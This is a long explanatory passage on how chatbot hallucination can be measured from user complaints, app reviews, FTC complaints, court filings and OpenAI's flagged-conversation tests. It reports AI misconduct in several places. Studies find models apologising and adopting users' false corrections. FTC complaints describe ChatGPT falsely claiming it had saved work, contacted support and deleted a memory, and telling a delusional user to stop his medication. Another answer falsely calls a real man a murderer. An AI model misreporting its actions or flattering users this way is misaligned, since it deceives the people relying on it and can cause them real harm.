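About a third of the conversations in the hand-labeled LMSYS sample (77 of 223) contained some feedback. At most 31, or 14% of the sample, contained a message pointing out an error. That is still far more than the 2% of conversations in which Google's programmers gave any rating, although the users and tasks were very different.

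These percentages leave out conversations that ended after one answer, because they contained no user reply to label. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed such conversations from the full million, which left 334,319. As a share of all conversations, the 14% would be about 5%.

Liu and colleagues labeled conversations more thoroughly, reading every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. They report that more than half of users' messages at later turns contained feedback. This figure needs some caution because other results in the paper imply very different overall shares. The counts by turn give about 83% of the labeled messages, while two sets of accuracy scores for the automatic labeler imply about 67% and 25%. Conversations may also get long because the first answer was unsatisfactory, so later messages aren't typical of all messages.

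Few complaints in these logs were about refusals rather than bad answers. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and they were about as common before complaints as before praise or in a random sample. Newer models that decline more questions might draw more complaints about refusals.

### What the labelers miss

Automatic labelers make enough mistakes to change the count of feedback substantially. Mixtral, the model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used, marked 134 passages as feedback in conversations the researchers had also checked by hand. They had marked 101, and only 58 passages matched, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Mixtral never used the label for pointing out an error without correcting it, so a company that relied on that label would have found no messages such as "That's wrong".

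Some of the labeler's false positives were debatable. After a chatbot had described how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The labeler classified this as a request for clarification, while the researchers classified it as a new question.

Liu and colleagues wrote better instructions, with worked examples, for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On short excerpts, the model found 69% of the feedback and made no false identifications. On whole conversations, which are closer to what a company would have to process, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of its identifications were correct.

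Mixtral's count of feedback was a third higher than the human count, while GPT-4o-mini's was about 40% lower. If one company used Mixtral and another used GPT-4o-mini to label identical transcripts, their published counts could therefore differ by more than a factor of two, unless they corrected for the models' errors. Newer models can also miss feedback. When Huang used one of OpenAI's GPT-6 models to detect users' pushback, it found only about 45% of the cases in a public collection of disagreements.

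People don't fully agree on what counts as feedback either. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two annotators in the 2024 study scored 0.65 and the two in the 2025 study scored 0.70. That is enough agreement for rough counts, but small changes in those counts over time could easily come from inconsistent labeling.

### Noise, or a signal that graders miss

Researchers disagree about how much these messages reveal. They first disagreed about whether complaints can improve chatbots, but the dispute also matters for counting errors, because a complaint that accurately identifies a fault should help correct it.

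In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained small models on answers that users had praised. GPT-4 judged the largest model's answers better than those of the same model without this training 78% of the time. But the figure was 75% for a model trained on randomly chosen chats, so most of the gain came from training on chats in general rather than on praised answers.

Liu and colleagues then took 1,000 answers with negative feedback from each log and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each answer. They gave the model only the original question for the first replacement, and added the old answer and the user's complaint for the second. A reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, then compared the two replacements.

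Replacements written with the complaint won only 48% of the comparisons on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat, even when the reward model was given the complaint. They should usually win if complaints are informative. When the reward model wasn't given the complaint, the figures fell to 19% and 9%. The researchers also trained two small models on the replacements. Training on those written with complaints mostly helped on a set of short questions, but on a harder set it did worse than training on those written from scratch. The researchers concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal for training.

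Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the graders instead. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by swapping one name for another or reversing cause and effect, and had a language model write the sort of complaint a user might type. Because they knew what was wrong with each answer, they could tell whether a revision had fixed it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without a complaint and 95.6% with one.

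They then took 1,000 complaints from real conversations:

| Model writing the revision | Resolved the complaint without seeing it | Resolved it after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then took the cases where only the revision written with the complaint had resolved it, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the one that had resolved the complaint only 34% of the time when the large model had revised real answers, and 54% of the time when the small model had. The judge seems to have favored style over content, since revisions written without a complaint changed style more and content less.

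The results from real conversations are weaker than they look. An automated judge decided whether each revision had resolved the complaint. When people checked its verdicts on 65 real cases, agreement was 0.24 on the same scale, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. "Resolved" also means that the revision did what the user asked, which is easier for a model that has read the request. If a user wrongly insisted that the Danube flows through twelve countries, a revision that changed "ten" to "twelve" could count as a success. The researchers told the judge to look for new errors, but it might miss them.

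The planted errors are better evidence. There too, the judge often missed the corrected answer, choosing it in only 54.6% of the large model's cases. It chose the corrected answer in about 81% of the small model's cases, apparently because the errors in them were easier to spot. Automated graders can clearly miss a real correction, so the reward model's results don't prove that users' complaints were worthless. But every complaint in this experiment was justified by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often real complaints are justified.

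Both groups may be partly right. In the 2026 study, Gemini 3 Flash classified 47.9% of real feedback as valid for any user asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. Much of the remaining feedback was personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Liu and colleagues didn't filter out such requests, so about half of the complaints in their data may not have applied to other users, even if the rest were accurate.

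The 47.9% includes complaints about missing information and safety, so it is closer to an upper limit on the share of feedback that reports a false statement, rather than the share of answers that are false.

The experiment with planted errors also shows that a typed correction can help a model fix more errors than a button press can. Telling the large model only that its answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down does, raised the share of errors it fixed by 3.4 percentage points. Pointing out the problem raised it by about 6 points, and explaining the fix raised it by 9.3. For the small model, the same three types of feedback raised the share by about 10, 17 and 32 points.

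### Users who correct true answers

A user's correction can be confident and specific but wrong. One person in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed factually correct replies as propaganda. A labeler that read only the user's messages would count the dismissal as an error report.

Part of Huang's study looks at what WildChat users typed after the chatbot clearly contradicted something they had said. Among users who replied, 19.3% pushed back when a language model judged the chatbot to be right, and 23.8% when it judged the chatbot to be wrong. Pushback was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely when the chatbot was judged wrong. In the experiments on dislikes and rejected advice, people were nearly three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one.

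The overall pushback rate after these contradictions was 20.5%, which implies that the chatbot was right in roughly three-quarters of these disagreements. If so, about 70% of the pushback was against correct replies, and a company that treated every such message as a report of a hallucination would usually be wrong.

This comes from a single exploratory preprint. When a second language model judged the replies, the difference was bigger. Users pushed back on 13.8% of correct replies and 26.6% of incorrect ones, but the two models often disagreed about which replies were correct. A reply could also count as incorrect because the chatbot had refused a request without good reason. These figures cover only replies that contradicted the user. Someone who asks a neutral question about the Danube has less reason to reject a true answer, because their pride is not at stake.

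### Chatbots that give way

Counting only the corrections that the chatbot accepted can mislead, because chatbots sometimes accept false ones. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that the Danube flows through ten countries, the user replies that it's twelve, and the chatbot apologises and agrees. In the log, this looks just like the student's correction of the mean, but the hallucination is the chatbot's second answer, which the user believes and is unlikely to report.

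In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight current models from different companies accept a false correction. They asked each model a question, then pushed a wrong answer on it three times. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about plain facts and in 29.7% of conversations about logic puzzles where disproving it meant combining at least four clues.

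Models adopted the user's answer mostly when they didn't know the answer themselves. In conversations about puzzles, they did so 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% of the time when they could solve it reliably. When two of the models were retested with reasoning at its maximum, they never adopted the user's answer on a puzzle or a set of equations. So an apology over a simple fact is better evidence of a real error than an apology over a hard problem, where the chatbot may have had no better idea of the answer than the user.

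Other tests have produced much higher rates. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a Llama model gave way about 60% of the time on one set of questions and 76% on another when users applied emotional pressure. Differences in models, languages and questions could contribute to the gap.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models in scripted arguments, including one with a user who insists that 5 × 9 is 54, and found that newer models gave in less often. If that holds for ordinary conversations, WildChat and LMSYS contain more cases of a model accepting a user's wrong correction than a similar collection of today's chats would.

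A chatbot can apologise without changing its answer. Parikh cites a study by Alnasser and colleagues that challenged 14 models and found that most of their apologies left the original claim unchanged. A program that searched for "I apologise" would count these as admissions of error.

### Regenerating, leaving and saying nothing

Users can also react to an answer without commenting on it. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) reports a survey of how people usually correct mistakes or refine what they have typed. In it, 94.1% said they send a follow-up message, but 70.6% also said they copy an earlier prompt, change it and send it again, and 23.5% said they start the conversation over. The percentages fit a group of only 17 people, so they are a rough guide at best. Still, they suggest that many corrections leave no message such as "that's wrong" for a labeler to find.

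Many chatbots also have a button that generates a new answer to the same question. A user might press it because the first answer was false, but also because it was dull, too long or cut off, or because they wanted a second poem to compare with the first. A count of regenerated answers is therefore weak evidence of hallucination. Comparing the answers can provide better evidence. If a chatbot answers first that the Danube flows through twelve countries and then that it flows through ten, at least one answer is false, whatever the user's reason for asking again.

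Silence is the hardest reaction to interpret. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped Petrak's original label for users who ignore an error and carry on, because applying it requires knowing that the answer was wrong. They did know this for 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which annotators had marked 48 errors of all kinds. Users gave feedback only 11 times. Even if each piece of feedback concerned a different error, 37 errors (77%) went unmentioned. The researchers think people have since come to expect more of chatbots and complain more readily.

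More recent conversations also contain errors that users didn't correct. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports a hand check of 50 conversations. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those responses contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books attributed to real authors. Users weren't always aware of the errors, and in two cases the user chose the response with the most mistakes.

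A user who leaves might have got what they needed, lost patience or believed something false. If a company treated leaving as a sign of satisfaction, it would give its chatbot credit for falsehoods that users believed. Huang found that users left slightly more often after the chatbot contradicted them than after it agreed with them, so treating leaving as a sign of a bad answer would penalise the chatbot for correcting users' mistakes.

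## Complaints in app reviews, to regulators and in court

Some people who discover a false answer complain in public, where anyone can read and count the complaints. A complaint may also come from someone other than the user, such as a mother reporting what a chatbot told her son or a lawyer exposing an invented case in an opponent's brief. These complaints can reveal errors that the user never noticed.

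### What 1.75% of reviews means

In *My AI is Lying to Me* (2025), Massenon, Gambo and colleagues looked for reports of hallucination in about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps, posted on Google's and Apple's app stores between January 2022 and December 2024. A search for terms such as "bot", "answer" and "generated" left about 350,000 reviews. A second search, for phrases such as "made up", "gibberish" and "wrong info", left about 20,000. Two researchers annotated 1,000 of these and confirmed that 350 described a hallucination.

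The study's main estimate is that about 1.75% of the reviews that passed both searches (350 of 20,000) report a hallucination. But the researchers annotated only 1,000 of those reviews, of which 35% reported a hallucination. The 1.75% figure is right only if none of the other 19,000 did.

The researchers describe two incompatible ways of choosing the 1,000 reviews, and which figure is closer to the truth depends on which one they used. According to one passage, they sampled at random within each category of app. That would make 35% a reasonable estimate for all 20,000 reviews, or about 7,000 reports. According to another passage, they took the 1,000 reviews that a program had ranked as most likely to describe a hallucination. The remaining reviews would then probably contain a smaller share of reports, and the total would be between 350 and 7,000. The researchers also give the program's precision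 as 65%, although 350 out of 1,000 is 35%.

Of all 3 million reviews, 350 reports is about 0.01% and 7,000 is about 0.2%. Neither figure is a hallucination rate, because the 3 million are reviews, not answers. A user who has received 40 false answers out of 2,000 might write one review or none. If that review says "it makes things up", it counts the same as one from a user who deleted the app after seeing a single false answer. Massenon and colleagues warn that their estimate applies to the filtered data and not to app reviews in general.

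### What reviewers complained about

The researchers sorted the 350 reports into seven types:

| Type of report | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A travel guide called Paris the capital of England | 38% |
| Nonsense or irrelevance | A story generator asked for a science-fiction plot listed farm animals | 25% |
| Invention | A recipe app made up a spice called "solar-salt" | 15% |
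| Self-contradiction, change of persona, malformed image or endless repetition | An avatar had three hands | 22% |

Only the factual errors and inventions are clearly hallucinations. Together they make up 53% of the reports, or about 185 reviews. Some of the self-contradictions would also qualify, such as giving both Saturday and Tuesday as the day of one event, but a work assistant's switch to slang and emojis would not, because it isn't a false statement.

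Most of the published examples are errors that most people would recognize without checking, such as the claim that Paris is the capital of England. The researchers also mention wrong historical dates, addresses and product details, which are harder to spot and which a reader of the reviews can rarely confirm. One reviewer complained that a chatbot "gave me completely wrong historical dates" without saying which dates. The annotators could confirm that this was a complaint about a hallucination, but not that the chatbot was wrong.

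Reviews that reported hallucinations gave an average of 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI features. Hallucinations no doubt lead some people to rate an app lower, but part of this gap may come from how the reviews were selected. The ranking program gave extra points to reviews with one or two stars and to reviews with angry wording. If the researchers chose the 1,000 top-ranked reviews, they had partly selected for low ratings before they measured them.

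Satisfied users also report errors, so a search of only one-star reviews would miss some reports. Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *What Users Value and Critique*, quote a reviewer who called an app "outstanding" but said it sometimes got well-established facts and simple maths wrong.

### How common accuracy complaints are

Chhetri and colleagues collected Google Play reviews of 292 apps that advertised AI features. After removing very short reviews and those not in English, they had 2.2 million. They used a language model to identify the 894,000 that were about AI features and extract what each reviewer liked or disliked. A clustering program then grouped the results into topics, and one review could count under several.

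Complaints about inaccurate or incomplete answers appeared in 32,040 reviews, or 3.6% of those about AI. Complaints about wrong maths solutions appeared in 36,353, or 4.1%. Since some reviews may contain both complaints, between 4.1% and 7.7% of the reviews about AI contain at least one. The most common complaint was about scanners, in 62,598 reviews. Many of the apps let students photograph a problem, and an app that misreads the photograph may correctly solve a different problem.

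Reviewers praised accurate, clear or otherwise helpful answers in 46,886 reviews, about one and a half times as many as complained about answers. The ratio of accurate to inaccurate answers may differ, because a reviewer who believed a false answer would probably have praised it.

AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025), in *Understanding the Challenges and Promises of Developing Generative AI Apps*, studied 676,066 Google Play reviews of 173 apps, after filtering out reviews with little content. They used a language model to assign each review one topic, and 238,163 reviews were mainly about generative AI features. The largest AI topic was performance, with 61,071 reviews.

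The researchers then read a random sample of reviews from each topic. Of the performance reviews, 27% discussed accuracy, but only 4% complained that it was inconsistent. Scaled up, that 4% is about 2,400 reviews, or 1% of those about AI. This estimate is very rough because their sampling rule implies that they read about a hundred performance reviews, so only about four made this complaint. The true share of AI reviews could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.6%.

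The three studies can be put on roughly the same scale by comparing complaints with reviews about AI:

| Study | Complaint | Share of reviews about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Massenon and colleagues | Any of the seven types | 0.1% to 2% |
| AlMulla and colleagues | Inconsistent accuracy | About 1% |
| Chhetri and colleagues | Inaccurate or incomplete answers | 3.6% |
| Chhetri and colleagues | Wrong maths solutions | 4.1% |

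The range in the first row runs from the 350 confirmed reports to the possible 7,000, and leaves out any report that the keyword searches missed.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the researchers counted. Chhetri and colleagues could count a review such as "great for essays, too expensive, and it got my history homework wrong" as an accuracy complaint, while AlMulla and colleagues would have had to assign it to a single topic, perhaps price. Chhetri and colleagues also included complaints about incomplete answers. The apps differed too, and users have more opportunities to catch a wrong answer from an app that solves equations than from one that draws cartoons.

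App reviews are good evidence that a type of error occurs in ordinary use, especially when many people independently describe the same one, but much weaker evidence that it is becoming more common. AlMulla and colleagues cite a 112% rise in downloads of AI chatbot apps in 2024, which could by itself double the number of complaints. Dividing complaints by the number of reviews removes most of that effect, but it doesn't correct for changes in what people expect. They also found that ratings in reviews about the quality of AI-generated content fell over time, and they attribute this to users becoming more demanding.

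### Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from fraud and deceptive business practices, and anyone can complain to it. In 2025 the technology site Gizmodo asked the FTC for a year of complaints about ChatGPT. The agency had received 93, according to Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'*.

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so the FTC received roughly one complaint for every 7.5 million users. This comparison is a little unfair because the users were all over the world and the FTC is an American agency, but even if only one user in ten were American, the FTC would have received one complaint for every 750,000 of them. At the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would handle nearly 10 billion messages in a year for each complaint.

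Many of the complaints were about problems other than false answers, such as subscriptions people couldn't cancel and money lost to fake ChatGPT sites. Gizmodo doesn't give a count for each subject, so the number that concerned hallucinations is unknown. It mostly published complaints about mental health because these stood out to its reporter, so they may not be typical of the 93.

A few of the complaints describe false statements and the harm they did, which a thumbs-down would not have recorded. A user in Pennsylvania with dangerously high blood pressure spent days writing with ChatGPT in April 2025. According to the complaint, ChatGPT claimed several times that it had saved the work, had contacted human support and was following up every hour. None of this was true, and the user got back mostly blank documents and fragments. Other people blamed ChatGPT's instructions for making a dog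 ill and for burning someone's skin.

In another case, a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication and had told him that his parents were dangerous. Her son was unlikely to flag an answer he believed. She complained to the FTC partly because she couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI.

The FTC complaints are unverified, and they are hard to investigate because names and other personal details are blacked out. Some complainants relied on ChatGPT's own explanation of what had gone wrong. One reported that ChatGPT had said it was "programmed to deceive users". That complaint proves at most that ChatGPT produced the statement, which can be as false as any of its other answers.

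FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. The complaints come from Consumer Sentinel, a database that the FTC shares with law enforcement and that also includes complaints from groups such as the Better Business Bureau. The FTC uses the complaints to choose what to investigate and to warn the public about fraud, but it doesn't reply to each one.

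The excerpts that FedScoop published cover many kinds of complaint. Two customers were angry about the usage limits on their Claude subscriptions. Some people had confused unrelated cryptocurrency services with xAI. Another user said that ChatGPT had claimed to delete a name from its memory but later mentioned it again. If this account is accurate, ChatGPT made a false statement about what it had done. FedScoop (2025) also published the released files, which include a long complaint about the privacy of shared ChatGPT links.

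The two totals don't show growth from 93 to 200, because the first covers one product and the second covers several companies. A round total may also reflect a limit on the request, since reporters sometimes ask for only a certain number of records. The FTC's *Closed FOIA Request as of May 6, 2024* lists a request for complaints about a toy brand, limited to the most recent ones if there were more than 200. FedScoop doesn't mention any such limit.

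Even a properly measured rise in complaints might have little to do with false answers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained to the FTC that they had lost a companion or that the new model had less empathy. News reports about the complaints could also prompt more of them, because readers would learn that the FTC accepts them.

### Complaints from the people described

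People are unusually well placed to recognise false statements about themselves, because they already know facts such as their own birthday and whether they have been to prison.

Noyb, a privacy group based in Austria, has filed complaints about this kind of error under European data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Its first complaint about ChatGPT, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot kept getting wrong. In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill a third. He had never been accused of any such crime, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town.

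Those true details make the falsehood worse, because a stranger who checked them might then believe the rest. In the reporting model, the noticing rate for this answer was close to 100% when Holmen asked the question, but could have been close to zero if an employer had asked. The employer would have had no reason to complain, and Holmen might never have learned why he didn't get the job.

Complaints like these two can prove that a chatbot produced a serious falsehood about a real person, if someone kept a copy of the answer. They can also force a regulator to decide whether a company must correct such statements. But they give almost no information about how often chatbots produce such falsehoods. A campaigning group with limited staff chooses a few strong cases, so the number it files depends on its budget and legal strategy as much as on the number of errors. Noyb said that ChatGPT had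 stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI let it search the web for information about people. Even if web search made such errors rarer everywhere, complaints could increase as more people looked themselves up.

### Invented cases in court filings

Users occasionally sue over a wrong answer. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family, and it told him he could apply after buying his ticket. He discovered the error only when he asked for the money and the airline refused, because its policy didn't allow retroactive applications. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

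Far more court decisions about hallucination involve people who used a chatbot to help write a legal argument and filed it with invented citations. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York about an injury on a flight. A lawyer for the passenger had used ChatGPT for research, and the brief cited several cases that didn't exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the reply was yes. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and neither could the judge, who fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

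The user in this story tried to check by asking the same chatbot. His opponents had a reason to check more thoroughly, because discrediting the brief would help their client. A legal citation gives the court, the year and usually the page, so a lawyer or judge with a legal database can establish in minutes that a case is missing. Few chatbot answers are read by someone who has such a strong reason to check them and can do it so easily.

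Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, mostly nonexistent cases and false quotations. These entries are much better evidence than an app review or an FTC complaint, because a judge has usually looked for the citation and given the person who filed it a chance to explain. The decisions also record the harm, such as fines and wasted legal costs.

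A judge can be nearly certain that a cited case doesn't exist but less sure that a chatbot invented it. People can invent or garble citations themselves, and a lawyer facing punishment may not be frank about using a chatbot. Even when the lawyer admits it, the decision may not identify the model, so the database is a poor guide to which chatbots invent the most cases.

The database also misses errors at several stages. A careful lawyer removes an invented case before filing. If one is filed, an opponent without a lawyer may not look it up, and a judge may ignore it or deal with it without a written decision. Subtler errors are probably more likely to go unnoticed. If a chatbot cites a real case but misstates what the court decided, a reader may confirm with a quick search that the case exists and check no further.

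Nobody knows how many filings people write with a chatbot's help, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the number of decisions. The number of decisions can rise even while chatbots improve. In a hypothetical example, people use chatbots for 10,000 filings in one year, and 2% of these cite a nonexistent case. Courts catch half of the 200 bad filings and write decisions about them, so the database gains 100 entries. A few years later, people use chatbots for 60,000 filings, and only 1% cite a nonexistent case. If judges have become more alert and catch three-quarters of these 600 bad filings, the database gains 450 entries, more than four times as many as before, even though the error rate has halved.

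Publicity could plausibly increase detection in this way, since a judge who has read about *Mata v. Avianca* is more likely to look up an unfamiliar case. A court may also take months to rule on a filing, and by then the chatbot company may have replaced the model that generated the fake citation.

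## How developers test models on conversations users flagged

A flag can still be useful after the company replaces the model that gave the false answer. If a user reported last year that ChatGPT had got a date wrong, OpenAI can put the same question to this year's model and check the new answer. A *flagged set* is a collection of conversations kept for this purpose. OpenAI published flagged-set results for six models between March and September 2026.

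A more persuasive model can receive fewer reports while making more errors, which is one of the main difficulties with counting flags. Testing models on flagged conversations avoids this difficulty because the developer checks the new answers for errors, including ones a user might not have noticed.

### How the test works

The fullest description is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a new model. The test has five steps:

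1. OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error.
2. It removes details that could identify people.
3. The new model answers the user's question.
4. An automated grader, a language model that can search the web, looks for factual errors in the new answer.
5. OpenAI calculates the claim-level and response-level error rates and compares them with an older model's.

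Removing personal details from conversations can introduce errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that fabricated facts increased in a separate test on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI suspected that its de-identification process was causing false positives. This could happen if, for example, the process deleted a birth date from a message asking how old someone is and the model made up a date to calculate the age.

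The grader can also make mistakes. Web access should help it check public facts, such as the number of countries on the Danube, but it may be unable to check a claim about a user's workplace. Suppose a new model cuts false claims from 4% to 3.08%, a reduction of 23%. If the grader catches every false claim but also marks 2% of true claims as false, the measured rate will fall from 5.9% to 5.0%, a reduction of only 15%, which understates the improvement.

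Some answers are hard even for a person to grade. In its launch announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI praises an answer to a student who had shared some algebra. The model first tells the student that the work is correct, then finds a mistake in it and solves the equation properly. Graders could disagree about whether to count the opening as a false claim, since the model corrected it a few lines later. OpenAI's system card has no rule for such cases.

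### Why hard conversations are useful

OpenAI says its hallucination tests are deliberately difficult and meant to give researchers a sensitive signal over time. Difficult questions make a test more sensitive. If an old model gave false answers to 5% of ordinary questions and a new model to 4%, a developer would have to check about 6,700 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates on a set of hard questions were 50% and 40%, which is the same 20% relative improvement, the developer would need only about 385 answers from each.

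The questions also come from real users, who ask every day about things a test writer might never think of, such as an obscure footballer's second club or the rules of a local parking scheme. Developers can give both models the same questions, so a change in what people ask about can't explain the difference between the models.

Developers can also use flagged answers to check whether particular errors have been fixed, just as programmers test each new version of their software for old bugs in case one comes back. Since July 2026, OpenAI has measured how often a new model repeats the specific error that a user reported.

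### OpenAI's results in 2026

OpenAI published the first results of the year in March, in its announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), and gave figures for GPT-5.4 when it launched that model the same month. The two most recent sets of results are in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March) | "Prior models" | 22.5% fewer hallucinations with web search, 9.6% fewer without |
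| GPT-5.4 (March) | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, responses 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.4 | Claims "23% more likely to be factually correct", responses with an error 3% less common |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | "Slightly fewer" errors, flagged error repeated significantly less often |
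| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | "Substantially fewer" errors, flagged error repeated significantly less often |

Each model did better than the one before it, but it's harder to say how much better because OpenAI changed what it reported from one launch to the next. For GPT-5.3 Instant, it didn't specify whether the percentages refer to claims or to whole responses. The figures with and without web search each compare a new model with an old one, so they don't show how much web search reduces hallucination.

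"37.3% fewer inaccurate claims" could mean that a smaller share of the model's claims was false or that it made fewer false claims in total. A model that wrote shorter answers would make fewer false claims even if the share stayed the same, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant is less wordy than its predecessor. The system card reports shares, so the 37.3% figure probably refers to the share too.

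GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but was much better at avoiding the error the user had flagged. This suggests that it often got the disputed fact right and something else wrong. For example, if a user had flagged "twelve" as the number of countries on the Danube, an answer that correctly said "ten" but put the river's source in Austria would avoid the flagged error and still contain another. So would an answer of "eleven".

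Astra improved most when it had very little time to reason before answering, so users who choose a slower setting may see less difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 made 33% fewer false claims than GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 made 23% fewer than GPT-5.4. These results can be combined, giving a reduction of about 48% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, only if OpenAI used the same conversations and the same grader both times. OpenAI warns that its safety scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable because the datasets and graders change, and the same may be true of its hallucination tests.

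### Why claims improved more than responses

GPT-5.5's result looks strange at first. If its claims were so much more accurate, its responses should have improved by more than 3%.

The wording is part of the problem. Read literally, "23% more likely to be factually correct" means the share of true claims rose by 23%. That share can't go above 100%, so at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims could have been true. This is possible on a hard set of questions, but it fits badly with responses improving by only 3%. If 75% of GPT-5.4's claims were true, for example, then 92% of GPT-5.5's were. Assuming errors were independent and GPT-5.4 made five claims per response, GPT-5.5 would have had to make about 17 per response to produce such a small improvement.

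OpenAI more likely meant that the share of *false* claims fell by 23%, which would match how it reported GPT-5.4's result. If so, a modest increase in length is enough to explain the gap.

If each response makes ten claims and 4% of claims are wrong, the earlier formula for independent errors gives 33.5% of responses with at least one error. Reducing the error rate per claim by 23% lowers it to 3.08%. If responses then make thirteen claims instead of ten, 33.4% of them contain an error, so the response-level rate barely improves. The 3% improvement that OpenAI reported would require an average of between twelve and thirteen claims. OpenAI gives the same explanation, that GPT-5.5 tends to make more factual claims per response than GPT-5.4.

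In this example, users read 0.4 false claims per response with either model, but about three more true ones with the new model. That helps users who wanted a thorough answer, but probably not those who wanted one number and now have to read thirteen claims to find it.

Along with longer responses, the difficulty of a flagged set could account for some of the gap. Flagged sets are meant to be hard, and when false claims are very common, nearly every response contains one, so even a large drop in the claim error rate barely changes the share of responses with an error. For example, if responses make ten claims each and the claim error rate falls from 30% to 23.1%, the share of responses with an error falls only from 97% to 93%.

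### The same reductions from different error rates

A percentage reduction doesn't reveal how many errors remain. Two invented cases would both produce GPT-5.4's published results, with false claims down 33% and responses with an error down 18%:

| | Claims per response | False claims | Responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, old model | 10 | 15.8% | 82% |
| Case A, new model | 10 | 10.6% | 67% |
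| Case B, old model | 10 | 4.0% | 33.5% |
| Case B, new model | 11.8 | 2.7% | 27.5% |

The new model still gets something wrong in two out of three responses in case A and in roughly one out of four in case B. OpenAI expects error rates on these flagged conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use and says nobody should read them as production rates.

The size of the reduction may not apply to ChatGPT's traffic as a whole either. Suppose conversations like those in the flagged set account for a fifth of ChatGPT's false answers. If a new model makes 37.3% fewer errors in these conversations and just as many in all others, it makes only about 7.5% fewer errors overall. Developers need a test on representative traffic to measure the change in the other conversations.

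### Choosing questions because a model failed them

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it may correctly answer a question the second time after getting it wrong the first. This can make a new model look better than it is.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, with a 50% chance of getting each of 100 hard questions wrong and a 5% chance of getting each of 900 easy ones wrong. On average, it gives 50 false answers to the hard questions and 45 to the easy ones, for an error rate of 9.5%. Suppose users flag all 95. If the same, unchanged model answers those 95 questions again, it will get about 27 wrong (25 hard and 2 easy), so its error rate on the flagged set will drop from 100% to 29%.

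Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Some of the original failures happened by chance and usually wouldn't recur if the same model tried again. Developers can correct for this by having the old model answer the questions again too, so that they compare fresh attempts from both models. OpenAI doesn't say whether it does this, but the 3% result for GPT-5.5 suggests that it does. Comparing GPT-5.5's new responses with the original flagged ones would probably have shown a much larger improvement through chance alone.

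Fresh attempts don't solve the related problem that models have lasting gaps in their knowledge. Two models that each always fail on 100 of 1,000 questions, with 40 failures in common, are equally accurate. But if the flagged set consists of the old model's failures, the old model will get all 100 wrong and the new one only 40, so the developer would report a 60% reduction in errors. If the set consisted of the new model's failures, the old model would appear to make 60% fewer errors.

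This bias especially affects the rate of repeating flagged errors, since the model that made an error is the most likely to make it again. The bias would be greatest if most flags came from the model that did worse in the comparison, and using flags from several older models would reduce it. OpenAI says the flags come from users of its "prior models" but doesn't name them.

There is some evidence that the bias isn't dominating OpenAI's results. For two models it published figures for both the flagged set and a set of difficult questions on high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance:

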